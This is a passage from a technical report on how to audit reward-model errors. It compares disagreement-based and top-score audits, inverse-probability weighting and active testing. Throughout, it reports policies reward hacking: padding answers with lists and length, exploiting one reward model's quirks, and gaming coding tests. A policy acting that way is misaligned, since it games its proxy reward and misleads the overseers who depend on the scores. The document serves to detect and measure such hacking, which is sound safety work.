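If five ensemble members each have error variance v and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, their disagreement is 0.2v, while the ensemble mean has an error variance of 0.84v. Adding more members with the same correlation cannot reduce that error variance below 0.8v.

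Low disagreement can mean either that the errors are small or that the members share them. We would expect a disagreement of 0.2 if each member's error variance v is 0.2 and the errors are independent, but also if v is 1 and the correlation r between members' errors is 0.8. The error variance of the five-member mean is 0.04 in the first case and 0.84 in the second, 21 times as large. The scores alone can't separate these cases, but subtracting gold labels from them exposes the shared error. If r is 0.8, a uniform audit of 200 answers would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.02, although noise in the experts' ratings would look like shared error and push the estimate up.

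Optimization then concentrates on the error that all five members share. Suppose that gold labels and errors are normal, that v and the variance of the gold labels are both 1, and that the company ranks answers by the mean of the five scores. The average gap among the top 1 percent is 1.65, compared with 1.88 for a single reward model, so the ensemble removes about an eighth of the gap. Shared error makes up about 95 percent (0.8/0.84) of the rest.

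In this example, the members' disagreement about an answer is statistically independent of their mean score and of the error in that mean. If the company audits the 200 answers with the most disagreement, about two will come from the top 1 percent of scores, as in a uniform audit, and the average gap in the sample will be about zero. Auditing the 100 highest-scoring answers would reveal the gap of 1.65.

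Disagreement becomes useful when v varies from one answer to another. Suppose that errors on strange answers are twice as large as those on ordinary ones, with the same correlation. Then 90 percent of the time, five members will disagree more about a randomly chosen strange answer than about an ordinary one. With two members this falls to 70 percent, because the difference between two scores is a noisy measure of spread.

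If r also varies, a disagreement audit can do worse than chance. A hack that inflates every member's score by the same amount produces less disagreement than an ordinary answer, so it falls to the bottom of the list. A top-score audit would still find it, because its score is high.

### Choosing comparisons to label

Most direct tests of targeting disagreement come from active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples people label and researchers measure the resulting model's accuracy. Active learning and auditing have different goals, but both depend on whether disagreement indicates mistakes.

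The variance rule had mixed results in the 2017 experiments with simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers called it "a crude approximation" and found that it impaired performance in some tasks, although by Gleave and Irving's count it improved efficiency in around three quarters of all the tasks. A later dissertation, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, investigated why and concluded that the benefit over random choice depends on two properties that vary strongly with the environment and the task.

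Gleave and Irving tried active learning with language models, using the Reddit summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Their algorithm chose 4,096 of about 93,000 comparisons to label. At each step it drew 16 comparisons at random and kept the one that looked most informative. They tried three definitions of "informative":

- The model's predicted probability was closest to 50 percent.
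- The variance of the ensemble's predictions was highest.
- A randomly chosen member gave the highest predicted reward (a method called Thompson sampling).

Over five training seeds, none of the three was significantly better than random choice. Thompson sampling favours high scores, so the experiment also roughly compares disagreement and score as targets, and it showed no clear advantage for either.

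To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with those of a reward model trained on the full dataset, which gave them the exact probability behind every label. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and the true prediction error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. They calculated that disagreement accounted for at most 13 percent of the variation in error.

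The negative result has limits. The algorithm chose from a fixed pool of ordinary summaries, on which the models were unlikely to disagree much. The researchers measured success by accuracy on comparisons, not by the results of optimizing against the reward model. They also studied only one kind of task.

Duan and colleagues had better results with process reward models, which judge each step of a mathematical solution. They compared active selection with random selection from 100,000 solutions, with labels from a larger language model, QwQ-32B. The active method selected a solution for labelling if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the heads' average probability of correctness was between 5 and 95 percent or their standard deviation exceeded half a percentage point.

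With half the labels, the actively trained model matched the F1 score (a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms) of a model trained on all of them. It beat a model trained on a randomly selected half by 3.3 percentage points. Using both criteria worked better than using either alone. When the algorithm used only disagreement, results improved as heads were added, up to about 32.

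The researchers chose the two thresholds by trying several values on the benchmark they report, which probably inflates the result somewhat, though most of the other settings they tried also beat random selection. The labels came from QwQ-32B, so the experiment measures savings in imitating that model, not people. The task probably helped too, because a step in a proof is usually right or wrong, so an uncertain prediction mostly reflects something the model hasn't learned. Preferences between summaries are often a matter of taste, and Gleave and Irving blame this for the failure of their method, which chose the predictions closest to 50 percent.

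### Ensembles as training rewards

Researchers have also used ensembles as the reward itself, and the results indicate how much error can be caught by checking where reward models disagree when a policy is strongly optimized against them. Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. In some runs, they flipped 25 percent of the training labels to imitate human inconsistency. They compared three ways to combine the ensemble's five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

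For best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by about 30 percent without label noise and by up to about 75 percent with it. Taking the lowest score or penalizing variance kept the gold score from falling. Taking the plain mean did not when labels were noisy, since one badly mistaken member can still pull the average up. Under reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and variance-penalty methods also needed a KL penalty, but only a twentieth as strong as the one a single reward model needed.

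Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They tested best-of-64 selection on Reddit summaries with their largest reward models. The chosen summary beat one from the starting policy 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with an ensemble that shared pretraining and 90.0 percent with one that didn't. Penalizing disagreement by subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gave 89.5 percent, slightly worse than the plain mean, so the benefit in this test came from averaging.

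Several reward hacks survived in the ensembles with different pretraining. In the chatbot task, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data contained lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the answers contained lists, both with the ensemble and with three of the individual reward models. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the posts. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less room for factual errors.

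People had found the same weakness for long summaries in the reward model of Stiennon and colleagues. Length had a slight advantage in the preference data but lists had none, so on lists the models seem to have extrapolated in the same wrong direction without support from the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where optimization takes a policy.

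The two teams' results are less contradictory than their titles suggest. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which gave the ensemble members no shared pattern to learn, so the members' errors were probably less correlated than errors learned from people. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained each policy roughly to convergence at every penalty strength, instead of measuring results during training. Their main judge, a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, detected less hacking than a language model not trained on those data.

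An auditor who read the highest-scoring chatbot answers would probably catch the list hack, since half of those answers were lists. Choosing answers by the members' disagreement would give the auditor no particular reason to read them.

Training on an ensemble with a disagreement penalty makes the problem worse. The penalty discourages answers on which the members disagree, so the remaining hacks will mostly be ones that all the members overrate. An auditor who uses the same ensemble's disagreement to choose checks will be examining the kind of output where training has already reduced hacks.

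### High score and high disagreement together

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to produce answers that score high on the reward model under test and very low on another. The policy's reward was the tested model's score minus about ten times the other model's score, provided that the tested model rated the answer above the starting policy's average for that prompt.

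They first measured whether disagreement predicts quality, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05 on ordinary answers, too weak to be useful, and −0.70 on answers from the adversarial policy. The tested model gave both sets similar average scores, so its scores alone would not have separated them. This fits the derivation, in which disagreement is informative only if errors are much larger on some answers than on others.

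The attack worked on three leading reward models. Four human annotators, who didn't know which method had produced which answer, compared 50 pairs per method and confirmed that the reward model had preferred the worse answer.

| Reward model | Confirmed errors, adversarial policy (%) | Confirmed errors, ordinary over-optimized policy (%) | What the reward model overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100 | 20 | Answers that repeat the prompt |
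| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83 | 24 | Nonsense in the middle of long text |
| Nemotron 340B | 79 | 18 | Text without punctuation |

Both conditions were necessary. The synthetic test counted an attack as successful only if the answer's gold score fell in about the bottom 2.5 percent. The full method succeeded 93 percent of the time. Success fell to zero when the researchers removed the requirement that the tested model score the answer above average, and to 16 percent when they gave the two models' scores equal weight.

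Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as the losing side of a comparison and trained the reward model again. They labelled none by hand, because the attack rarely produced a good answer. Policies could then train for two to three times as many steps before quality declined, and after two rounds the attack stopped working. The procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary training. They concede that the procedure will miss any answer that all the reward models overrate.

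Lightman and colleagues used an answer key to find the highest-scoring solutions with wrong final answers, which they sent to labellers. Here the second reward model takes the place of the key. It is a much weaker check, but it works on tasks that have no answer key.

*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, by Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), gives a theoretical reason to combine the two signals. They study an agent that learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, in which only a few steps can receive reward labels. Assuming that rewards are linear in known features, they bound how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. The part of the bound that labels can reduce is the reward model's uncertainty, averaged over the situations that the best policy would visit, so uncertainty in other situations does not add to the bound.

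Nobody knows in advance which situations the best policy visits, so their method estimates them from the current reward model. It labels steps whose reward is uncertain and that can lead to situations the model rates highly. In their navigation example, labelling by uncertainty alone may choose a place far from any good route, while labelling by predicted value alone may rely on a reward model that is wrong. Similarly, experts need not check an unfamiliar answer that no optimized policy would give. With few labels, the method performed nearly as well as full labelling, but this result comes from control problems rather than language models.

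Their measure of uncertainty depends on how far a case lies from the labelled ones in feature space. Unlike ensemble disagreement, it therefore stays high on unfamiliar cases even if every model would extrapolate in the same way. It can still miss a hack whose features resemble those of good answers.

Another method uses no second reward model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a classifier, called an auditor, on the activations of the reward model's second-to-last layer (the numbers from which it computes a score). They trained it against a policy that tried to get high scores without detection, then used its output to reduce the reward of suspicious answers. With this method, 18.4 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's coding answers gamed the tests, compared with 56.9 percent under ordinary reinforcement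 learning, 40.6 percent with a reward-model ensemble and 36.4 percent with the method of Bukharin and colleagues. Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference to training-data biases shared by both reward models in the disagreement method, though they don't report how much those models actually disagreed. The classifier learned from examples that a formula had selected as likely hacks, so it is another proxy. It could help decide which answers experts should check, but its outputs aren't gold labels.

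### Choosing between score and disagreement

Auditing where reward models disagree works better than auditing the highest scores when the proxy score can't rank the suspect outputs, or when the policy has exploited the quirks of one reward model. If the company trained its chatbot against a single reward model, it can score the answers with others that have different pretraining and ideally different preference data. Low scores from these models on the answers the first model scored highest would point to errors specific to the first model. Disagreement is also useful before optimization begins, for finding kinds of prompts and answers that the preference data didn't cover.

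Auditing the highest-scoring outputs works better than auditing those with the most disagreement when the ensemble members share a base model and data, and especially when the policy was trained against the ensemble itself. The errors left among the highest-scoring outputs are then mostly shared by the members, so comparing the members will not expose them.

Many teams would do well to restrict the audit to high-scoring answers and use disagreement within that group. The company could take its 500 highest-scoring answers, send 100 of them to the experts at random, and then send the 100 of the remaining 400 that an outside reward model rates lowest. If 10 percent of the random checks and 25 percent of the disagreement checks find hacks, the outside model is helping, and the company can rely on it more in the next round. If the two rates are similar, both reward models probably overrate the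 hacks among the top answers, and the company should go back to choosing by score. Neither set of checks can be used to estimate the average gap over all 10,000 answers.

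## Statistics: how targeted audits distort the average gap

To estimate the average gap from a targeted audit, the company has to give every answer some chance of being checked and record that chance. This can make the estimate less precise, and how much less depends on how the company divides its checks.

Suppose 10,000 answers pass an automatic check, which gives each a proxy score of one, and a reward model then ranks them. Hacks make up 30 percent of the 1,000 highest-ranked answers and 2 percent of the other 9,000, for a total of 480 hacks (300 plus 180). The average gap is therefore the overall hack rate, 4.8 percent. The company doesn't know these hack rates and has 200 audits to estimate them.

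### Four ways to spend 200 audits

A uniform audit finds 200 × 0.048 = 9.6 hacks on average. For a yes-or-no result, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of checks. Here it is √(0.048 × 0.952 / 200) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. Finding ten hacks would give an estimate of 5 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 2 to 8 percent. This calculation and those below ignore the finite-population correction, a small reduction in error when the sample is a sizeable share of the whole group.

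If all 200 audits go to the top 1,000, auditors find 200 × 0.3 = 60 hacks and report a rate of 30 percent, more than six times the true one. This is a fair estimate for the top 1,000, with a standard error of 3.2 points, but it gives no information about the other 9,000 answers. The overall rate could be anywhere from 3 percent, if all the others are sound, to 93 percent, if all of them are hacks. Without any inference from the sample to the rest of the top 1,000, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 98.6 percent, since only 60 answers are known to be hacks and 140 are known to be sound. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) calls limits of this kind identification bounds. Tax authorities have the same difficulty when they estimate unpaid tax from the returns they found suspicious.

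Now suppose that the company draws 100 answers at random from the top 1,000 and 100 at random from the rest. It finds 30 + 2 = 32 hacks. The raw rate, 32 out of 200, is 16 percent, which is far too high because the top supplies half of the sample but only a tenth of the answers. Giving each band its true share corrects this:

0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.048

The standard error combines the errors of the two bands:

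√(0.1² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 100 + 0.9² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 100) = 0.013

So the split audit finds more than three times as many hacks as the uniform audit and estimates the average gap slightly more accurately, with an error of 1.3 points instead of 1.5.

Without the correction, a larger sample would not help. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that compare customer-service systems using a language model's scores and occasional human audits. It proves that the plain average of selectively audited results can converge to the wrong value even with infinitely many audits. The limit is an average that weights each answer by its chance of being audited. With equal numbers from the two bands, that limit is 16 percent.

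The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out in 1934 how to divide a fixed number of checks so that the error of the overall average is as small as possible. Each band should receive checks in proportion to its share of the population multiplied by the standard deviation of the results within it. For the top band this product is 0.1 × √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.046, and for the rest it is 0.9 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.126. The top therefore receives 0.046 / (0.046 + 0.126), or 27 percent of the 200 audits, which is 53. The audit finds 53 × 0.3 + 147 × 0.02, or about 19 hacks, and its standard error is

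√(0.1² × 0.21 / 53 + 0.9² × 0.0196 / 147) = 0.012

or 1.2 points. A uniform audit would need about 310 checks to be as precise.

The table applies the same formulas to a range of splits.

| Audits in the top 1,000 | Audits elsewhere | Hacks found on average | Standard error of the overall rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 147 | 19 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 32 | 1.3 |
| 125 | 75 | 39 | 1.5 |
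| 160 | 40 | 49 | 2.0 |
| 190 | 10 | 57 | 4.0 |

The estimate's error changes little between 20 and 100 audits of the top-scoring outputs, so a team that also wants to find hacks can go well past Neyman's split with almost no loss of precision. Beyond 125, the error exceeds that of a uniform audit and grows quickly.

### Weighting each result by its chance of selection

The calculation by bands is a special case of a method that Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952, often called inverse-probability weighting. Let π be an output's inclusion probability (its chance, known in advance, of being audited), let g be its gap, and let N be the number of outputs. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is

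average gap ≈ (1/N) × sum of g/π over the audited outputs

In the 100/100 split, an answer in the top band has an inclusion probability of 100/1,000, or one in 10, and any other answer has 100/9,000, or one in 90. Each hack found in the top band therefore counts as 10 hacks in the estimate, and each one found elsewhere counts as 90. The estimated total is 30 × 10 + 2 × 90 = 480 hacks.

The proof that the estimate is unbiased takes two lines. Let A be one for an audited output and zero for any other, so that the expected value of A is π. Then, summing over all N outputs,

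expected estimate = (1/N) × sum of E[A] × g/π

= (1/N) × sum of π × g/π = (1/N) × sum of g

which is the true average gap. Nothing in the argument depends on how gaps relate to scores or on whether the reward model ranks answers well. It does require the auditor to fix the probabilities before seeing the gold labels and to know them exactly. Each probability must also be above zero, because otherwise the step from the first line to the second divides zero by zero.

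The same audit can estimate average quality. Every answer has a proxy score, so the average proxy score has no sampling error, and subtracting the estimated average gap from that score estimates the average gold label. In the example, all the answers passed the cheap check and an estimated 4.8 percent are hacks, so about 95.2 percent are sound. Ao and colleagues estimate the quality of each customer-service system this way. In their illustration, a proxy score costs one cent and a human audit costs 20 cents.

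### Where weighting fails

Applying the weights does not correct the estimate from an audit that covers only the top 1,000 answers. Each of those answers had a one-in-five chance of selection, so the 60 hacks count as 300, and the estimate is 3.0 percent. This is 1.8 points too low because the audit could not reach the other 180 hacks. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, prove that, in general, such an estimate falls short by whatever the ignored outputs contribute to the average. Reading more of the top answers does not reduce the shortfall.

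Fixed rules such as "read the highest-scoring answers first" give every answer a probability of zero or one of being read, so no estimate of the unread total is unbiased unless the auditor adds assumptions. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) makes the same point about reading the largest or most uncertain texts first when people review administrative texts that language models have already read. A company may have good reasons to think that its lower-ranked answers are sound, but an audit that never checks them can't confirm it.

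A different problem is that very small inclusion probabilities make the estimate vary widely between audits. Suppose the company sends 190 audits to the top 1,000 answers and ten to the other 9,000. Each of those 9,000 answers has a 1 in 900 chance of being audited, so a single hack found among them counts as 900 hacks and adds nine points to the estimated rate. About 82 percent of the time, the ten checks find no hack and the estimate is close to 3 percent. Otherwise they usually find one, and the estimate jumps to about 12 percent. The average over many repeated audits is 4.8 percent, as the proof shows it must be, but hardly any single audit would produce an estimate near that figure.

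A milder form of this fault can go unnoticed. In the 100/100 split, there is a 13 percent chance that the 100 checks outside the top find no hack. The estimate is then about 3 percent, and the usual formula gives a standard error of only 0.5 points because the results in the larger band don't vary. The reported interval would be roughly 2 to 4 percent, which excludes the true rate. A rough safeguard is the rule of three: if n checks find no errors, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. For 100 clean checks that is 3 percent of the 9,000 answers, which would add 2.7 points to the overall rate.

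### Why spread matters and size does not

Neyman's rule depends on how much gaps vary within a band, not on how large they are on average. If the reward model overrates every answer in a band by exactly 1.65 points, one audit reveals the error and further audits add nothing. If the errors instead range from zero to three points, each audit gives only a rough idea of their average, so more audits are needed.

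The hack example shows that a larger gap can come with a smaller standard deviation. If 98 percent of the top 1,000 answers were hacks instead of 30 percent, the gap at the top would be more than three times as large. But a yes-or-no result varies as much at 98 percent as at 2 percent, so both bands would have the same standard deviation, 0.14. Neyman's rule would then give the top only 20 audits, its proportional share, while a team looking for hacks would send every audit there.

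This holds when the auditor fixes the number of checks in each band. If a separate random draw decides whether to audit each answer, the number of audits in a band varies by chance, and the plain Horvitz–Thompson sum rises and falls with it. Large gaps then add variance even if they are all identical, so the best audit probabilities depend on the typical size of the gap. The usual remedy is to predict each answer's gap, average the predictions over all the answers, and use the weighted audits only to correct the predictions' errors. The auditor should then check more often where gaps tend to be further from their predictions. Poor predictions don't bias the result, as long as the auditor doesn't use an answer's own gold label to predict its gap.

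In the normal model discussed earlier, with gold labels and noise both of variance 1, the gap has the same standard deviation (0.71) among answers at every score. If the company sorts its answers into many narrow score bands, Neyman's rule assigns checks to each band in proportion to its size, so the top 1 percent gets two of the 200. The standard error of the average gap is then 0.71/√200 = 0.05, compared with 0.07 for a uniform audit that ignores the scores. All of that improvement comes from using the scores to sort the answers, and checking the top bands more heavily would reduce it.

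Targeted checks are still valuable for measuring the gap at the top. If the company moves its checks so that 50 land in the top 1 percent, the error of the overall average gap rises only from 0.05 to about 0.06, while the error of the mean gap in the top 1 percent falls from about 0.5 to about 0.1. The trade makes sense for a company that plans to ship best-of-64 winners, since nearly half of them come from that region.

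Top-score audits also help estimate the average gap if errors vary more among top-scoring answers than elsewhere, as they do in the running example because of hacks. The same may be true of reward models if they score strange answers more erratically and those answers are concentrated among the top scores. The company can check this only by auditing some answers in each score band.

### Active testing

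Machine-learning researchers use the term "active testing" for carefully choosing which test cases to label. They usually do this to estimate a trained model's average loss, where loss measures how wrong the model is on a single case. Estimating average loss raises the same statistical problem as estimating the average gap, with the model's prediction in place of the proxy score.

Farquhar and colleagues supplied the weights. Their method draws cases one at a time without replacement, and each draw may depend on the labels seen so far. The m-th of M labelled cases, out of N, receives the weight

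1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

where q is the probability that the selection rule gave that case at that step. If the rule is uniform, q equals 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is one. The weights are also all one if the auditor ends up labelling everything. For the company's 200 audits, suppose that each draw has an even chance of coming from the top 1,000 or from the rest. A top answer drawn first would then have a weight of 0.22, and any other answer drawn first would have a weight of 1.78.

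Farquhar and colleagues checked the 15 most-cited peer-reviewed papers that used active learning on images and built on one well-known method. Only two mentioned the bias that selective labelling causes, and neither corrected it. This may have done little harm. When Farquhar and colleagues trained neural networks on actively chosen data, correcting the bias made the results the same or slightly worse, apparently because the bias partly offset overfitting. Bias has no such benefit when evaluating a finished model, so they recommend correcting it there. Training audits like those of Li and colleagues are a separate problem, because they are meant to produce a better update rather than an accurate average.

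Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the loss is never negative and the selection probabilities are proportional to each case's loss, the weighted estimate is exactly right for any number of labels. Nobody can sample that way, because it requires knowing the losses in advance. The theorem also doesn't carry over directly to gaps that can be negative, as they are when a faulty test rejects a correct program.

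*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) approximates the ideal by training a second model, called a surrogate, to predict each case's loss, and then sampling in proportion to the prediction. On the simpler of the paper's image-classification datasets, this method needed about a quarter as many labels as uniform sampling for the same precision. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, it needed about half as many. Without the weights, the estimates clearly overstated the tested model's error.

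Their sampling rule differs from Neyman's, and the difference matters for yes-or-no results. Suppose the company knows the hack rates of the two bands and samples answers in proportion to them. Each top answer is then 15 times as likely to be chosen as any other, and 125 of the 200 audits go to the top. The standard error is 1.5 points, exactly the same as for a uniform audit. Sampling in proportion to the square root of the hack rate would send 60 audits to the top and reduce the error to 1.2 points. An expected-loss rule works well when the surrogate predicts individual losses closely, but a reward model that only separates answers into a risky band and a safer one falls far short of that.

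Active testing worked only when the surrogate was good enough. When Kossen and colleagues used an ordinary neural network's own uncertainty to choose test images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, they did worse than with uniform sampling. The network was confident about some of its mistakes, so this method rarely selected them. A random forest, a much simpler model, did better than every other surrogate they tried on that task because its mistakes differed from the network's. This is a reason for the company to choose audits with a reward model other than the one that trained the policy.

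Kossen and colleagues also found that a popular active-learning rule did worse than simple predictive uncertainty. The rule selects cases where the model would learn from a label and avoids those that are merely noisy. But noisy cases also add to the average loss, so an estimate of that average has to sample them. An audit of the average gap may therefore need more checks on answers that split people evenly, if gold labels vary a lot among them, even though such answers are a poor choice for finding a reward model's mistakes.

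Later work has extended the method to language models. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, found that the surrogate can be smaller than the model under test and needs no retraining as labels arrive. They built it by in-context learning, putting labelled examples in a model's prompt. They also propose a way to estimate, from a single run, how well the sampling is working. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) covers tasks with free-form answers and reports results close to those of a Neyman allocation computed from the true spreads.

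### Trading bias for a smaller error

Weights remove bias but add variance, so an unweighted estimate can be closer to the truth. *PAIR* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects with a frozen policy in reinforcement learning, where generating long answers takes most of the compute. Its method generates the opening of each answer, predicts which answers are worth finishing, and finishes a random selection, recording each answer's probability of being selected. It estimates the policy gradient, the direction in which training should change the policy, rather than the gap between proxy and gold.

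The researchers generated every answer in one fixed set of candidates to completion and computed the exact gradient. They then simulated each selection method 50,000 times, always with about 46 percent of the compute needed to complete every answer.

| Selection method | Bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, weighted | 0.0012 | 0.154 |
| Targeted, unweighted | 0.0227 | 0.050 |
| Targeted, weighted (PAIR) | 0.0019 | 0.145 |

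The unweighted method had by far the largest bias but also the lowest mean squared error. Mean squared error is the variance plus the squared bias, and here the squared bias is only about 0.0005, or 1 percent of the total. The weighted methods' remaining bias is about what chance alone would leave after 50,000 simulations. Targeted sampling with weights barely improved on uniform sampling with weights.

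Averaging repeated estimates shrinks the variance but does not reduce the bias. On these figures, the weighted method would become more accurate than the unweighted one only after about 185 independent repetitions. The company still has reason to keep its weights, because in the 100/100 split the raw hack rate is 11 points too high, whereas the weighted rate has a standard error of 1.3 points. Selection distorted the PAIR estimate only slightly, but it distorts a hack rate badly when the score that guides the audit also predicts the hacks.

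The table also deserves some caution. In a separate comparison, Nomand and colleagues report an error of 0.218 for the version without the correction, worse than PAIR's 0.145, and they don't reconcile that figure with the 0.050.

Another of their results applies to audits in which people compare answers. Each term in the PAIR gradient involves two answers, so the correct weight is one divided by the probability that both are finished. Using each answer's own probability instead left a bias of 0.0094, less than half the unweighted bias but well above PAIR's. A company that selects answers separately and then asks experts which of two is better needs to record the probability of selecting the pair.

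### A floor under every probability

The simplest protection against both zero and tiny probabilities is to give every output a minimum chance of being audited. Kossen and colleagues set such a floor so that a badly calibrated surrogate could not produce enormous weights. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking a fixed fraction of outputs uniformly at random and the rest by any rule the team prefers, including one that always takes the highest score.

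If the floor alone would yield 100 audits across all the outputs, a single hack can add at most one percentage point to the estimated hack rate. If it would yield only 20, a hack can add up to five.

A high floor leaves less room for targeting. When Nomand and colleagues set the floor at 0.02, the uneven weights cut the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted observations that would be as informative) to 41 percent, and the mean squared error was 0.162. A floor of 0.15 kept the effective sample size at 84 percent, but the error was still 0.159 because the design had become nearly uniform. Their default floor, between these two, gave the lowest error of the three, 0.145.

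*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) sets a minimum rate for auditing language-model judges. An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, and a judge model reads the record and decides whether the agent succeeded. Evaluators often measure the judge's error rates once, on a human-labelled sample, and use them to correct every agent's success rate. This fails if the judge makes different mistakes on different kinds of record, since agents differ in the records they produce. In a partly simulated benchmark of four agents, the standard correction was wrong by as much as 0.245 on a scale from zero to one, and it never ranked the four correctly in 250 repetitions. Random human audits with weighting kept the bias below 0.003.

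Their design sets each record's audit probability in proportion to the estimated standard deviation of the gold label for records of its kind, subject to the floor and a cap of one. The standard deviations are unknown at first, so evaluators estimate them from an initial random wave of audits and use the estimates in a second wave. They assign each record to one of the waves before any audits begin.

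Targeting added little to the weighting in their tests. The mean absolute error was 0.023 with uniform audits and 0.021 with targeted ones. In a separate simulation, uniform auditing had 7.7 percent more variance than the best possible allocation. The two-wave design had 7.6 percent more with 20,000 records and 1.8 percent more with 500,000. With 20,000 records, the precision lost in learning where to look about cancelled the gain from targeting. The gains are larger when the bands differ more. In the hack example, a uniform audit has 55 percent more variance than Neyman's split. In an earlier version of their paper, Ao and colleagues report that Neyman-style auditing cut total costs by 48 to 50 percent in synthetic tests. The main results of Ameur and colleagues are also partly synthetic, and they say the method still needs trials with live judges.

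A small pilot can lead to a poor allocation of the remaining audits. If the company spent 60 of its 200 audits on a proportional pilot, six would land in the top band and 54 elsewhere. A third of the time, those 54 would find no hack. The estimated spread outside the top band would then be zero, and Neyman's rule would send all the remaining audits to the top. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a study of regressions that rely on a language model's labels, uses a 30 percent pilot and sets floors on the estimated spread with the rule of three. With 54 clean checks, that rule would put the hack rate outside the top band at up to 5.6 percent, so most of the remaining audits would go outside the top band. In that study, Neyman allocation reduced the variance of the corrected estimate by 21 to 42 percent when the labels were weak and by 6 to 19 percent when they were better.

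The team can also adjust its sampling to how reliable its uncertainty scores are. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) gives each data point a labelling probability based on a model's uncertainty. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, warn that bad uncertainty scores can make this noisier than uniform sampling. Their method moves the probabilities towards uniform when the scores are unreliable, and is designed never to do worse than uniform sampling.

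Teams also tend to stop auditing once the answer looks clear, which makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. Ameur and colleagues simulated auditors who recalculated a 95 percent interval after each of up to 3,000 records. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5 percent of runs. Intervals designed for continuous monitoring did so in 99.5 percent of runs, but they were wider on average. A company that plans to check only once, after all 200 audits, can use the ordinary interval.

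### A design for the 200 audits

The company can use half its audit budget to give every answer a minimum chance of being audited and the other half to target the top answers. Each of the 10,000 answers gets a 1 percent chance of an audit, and each of the top 1,000 gets an additional, independent 10 percent chance. A top answer then has an overall probability of 1 − 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.109, and any other answer has 0.01. On average this produces 199 audits, 109 of them in the top 1,000. The total is 199 rather than 200 because about one answer is selected both ways.

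The audits find about 34 hacks. If the company averages within each band and then weights the bands by their true shares, the standard error of the overall rate is 1.4 points, slightly lower than with a uniform audit. The standard error of the hack rate in the top 1,000 is 4.4 points, compared with about 10 for a uniform audit, which would place only 20 checks there.

The targeted half need not be random, because the floor already gives every answer a chance of being checked. The company could send experts the 100 top answers that an outside reward model rates lowest. These are certain to be checked, so each counts once in the estimate, and the floor covers everything else. Suppose that 60 of the 100 are hacks. The audit then finds about 64 hacks, but the error of the overall rate rises to 1.9 points, because only about nine checks cover the remaining 900 top answers, which contain 240 hacks.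 *Counting Under Disagreement* mentions combining a fixed high-value set with random checks of the remainder, but does not test it.

For every answer, audited or not, the company should store its rank, band and inclusion probability, and for each audited answer the gold label as well. It should record the probabilities, and the version of the policy that produced each answer, before any expert sees an answer. If someone adds a suspicious answer by hand, it can go into the list of known hacks but not into the estimate, unless the random draw also selected it. A later analyst can then use this log to estimate the average gap, the gap at the top, or the rate for a group of answers that nobody had thought of when the audit began.

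## Training experiments: where to spend audits

An audit during training can change the policy while it is still learning, whereas a review of code written by a finished model shows what training has already produced. But many training runs score answers pass or fail, so all accepted answers tie for the top score. An auditor who can check only a third of them needs some other basis for choosing which ones.

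### How accepted errors multiply

Moya and colleagues prove that training logs can't reveal hacks. They also work out how hacks spread when a policy trains on a flawed check, tracking the share of answers that the check accepts and the share of accepted answers that are hacks. If acceptance rises from 50 to 80 percent while the hacked share rises from 30 to 70 percent, the average reward rises by more than half, but the share of answers that are correct falls from 35 to 24 percent.

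Two effects change the share of accepted answers that are hacks during training. First, hacks contribute to each update in proportion to that share, so the more common they are, the more training reinforces them. Second, depending on the model, changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also favour hacks over correct answers, or may hold hacks back. In simulated decision problems where hacks began as 10 percent of accepted answers, reward and correctness rose together. When they began as 30 percent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell throughout.

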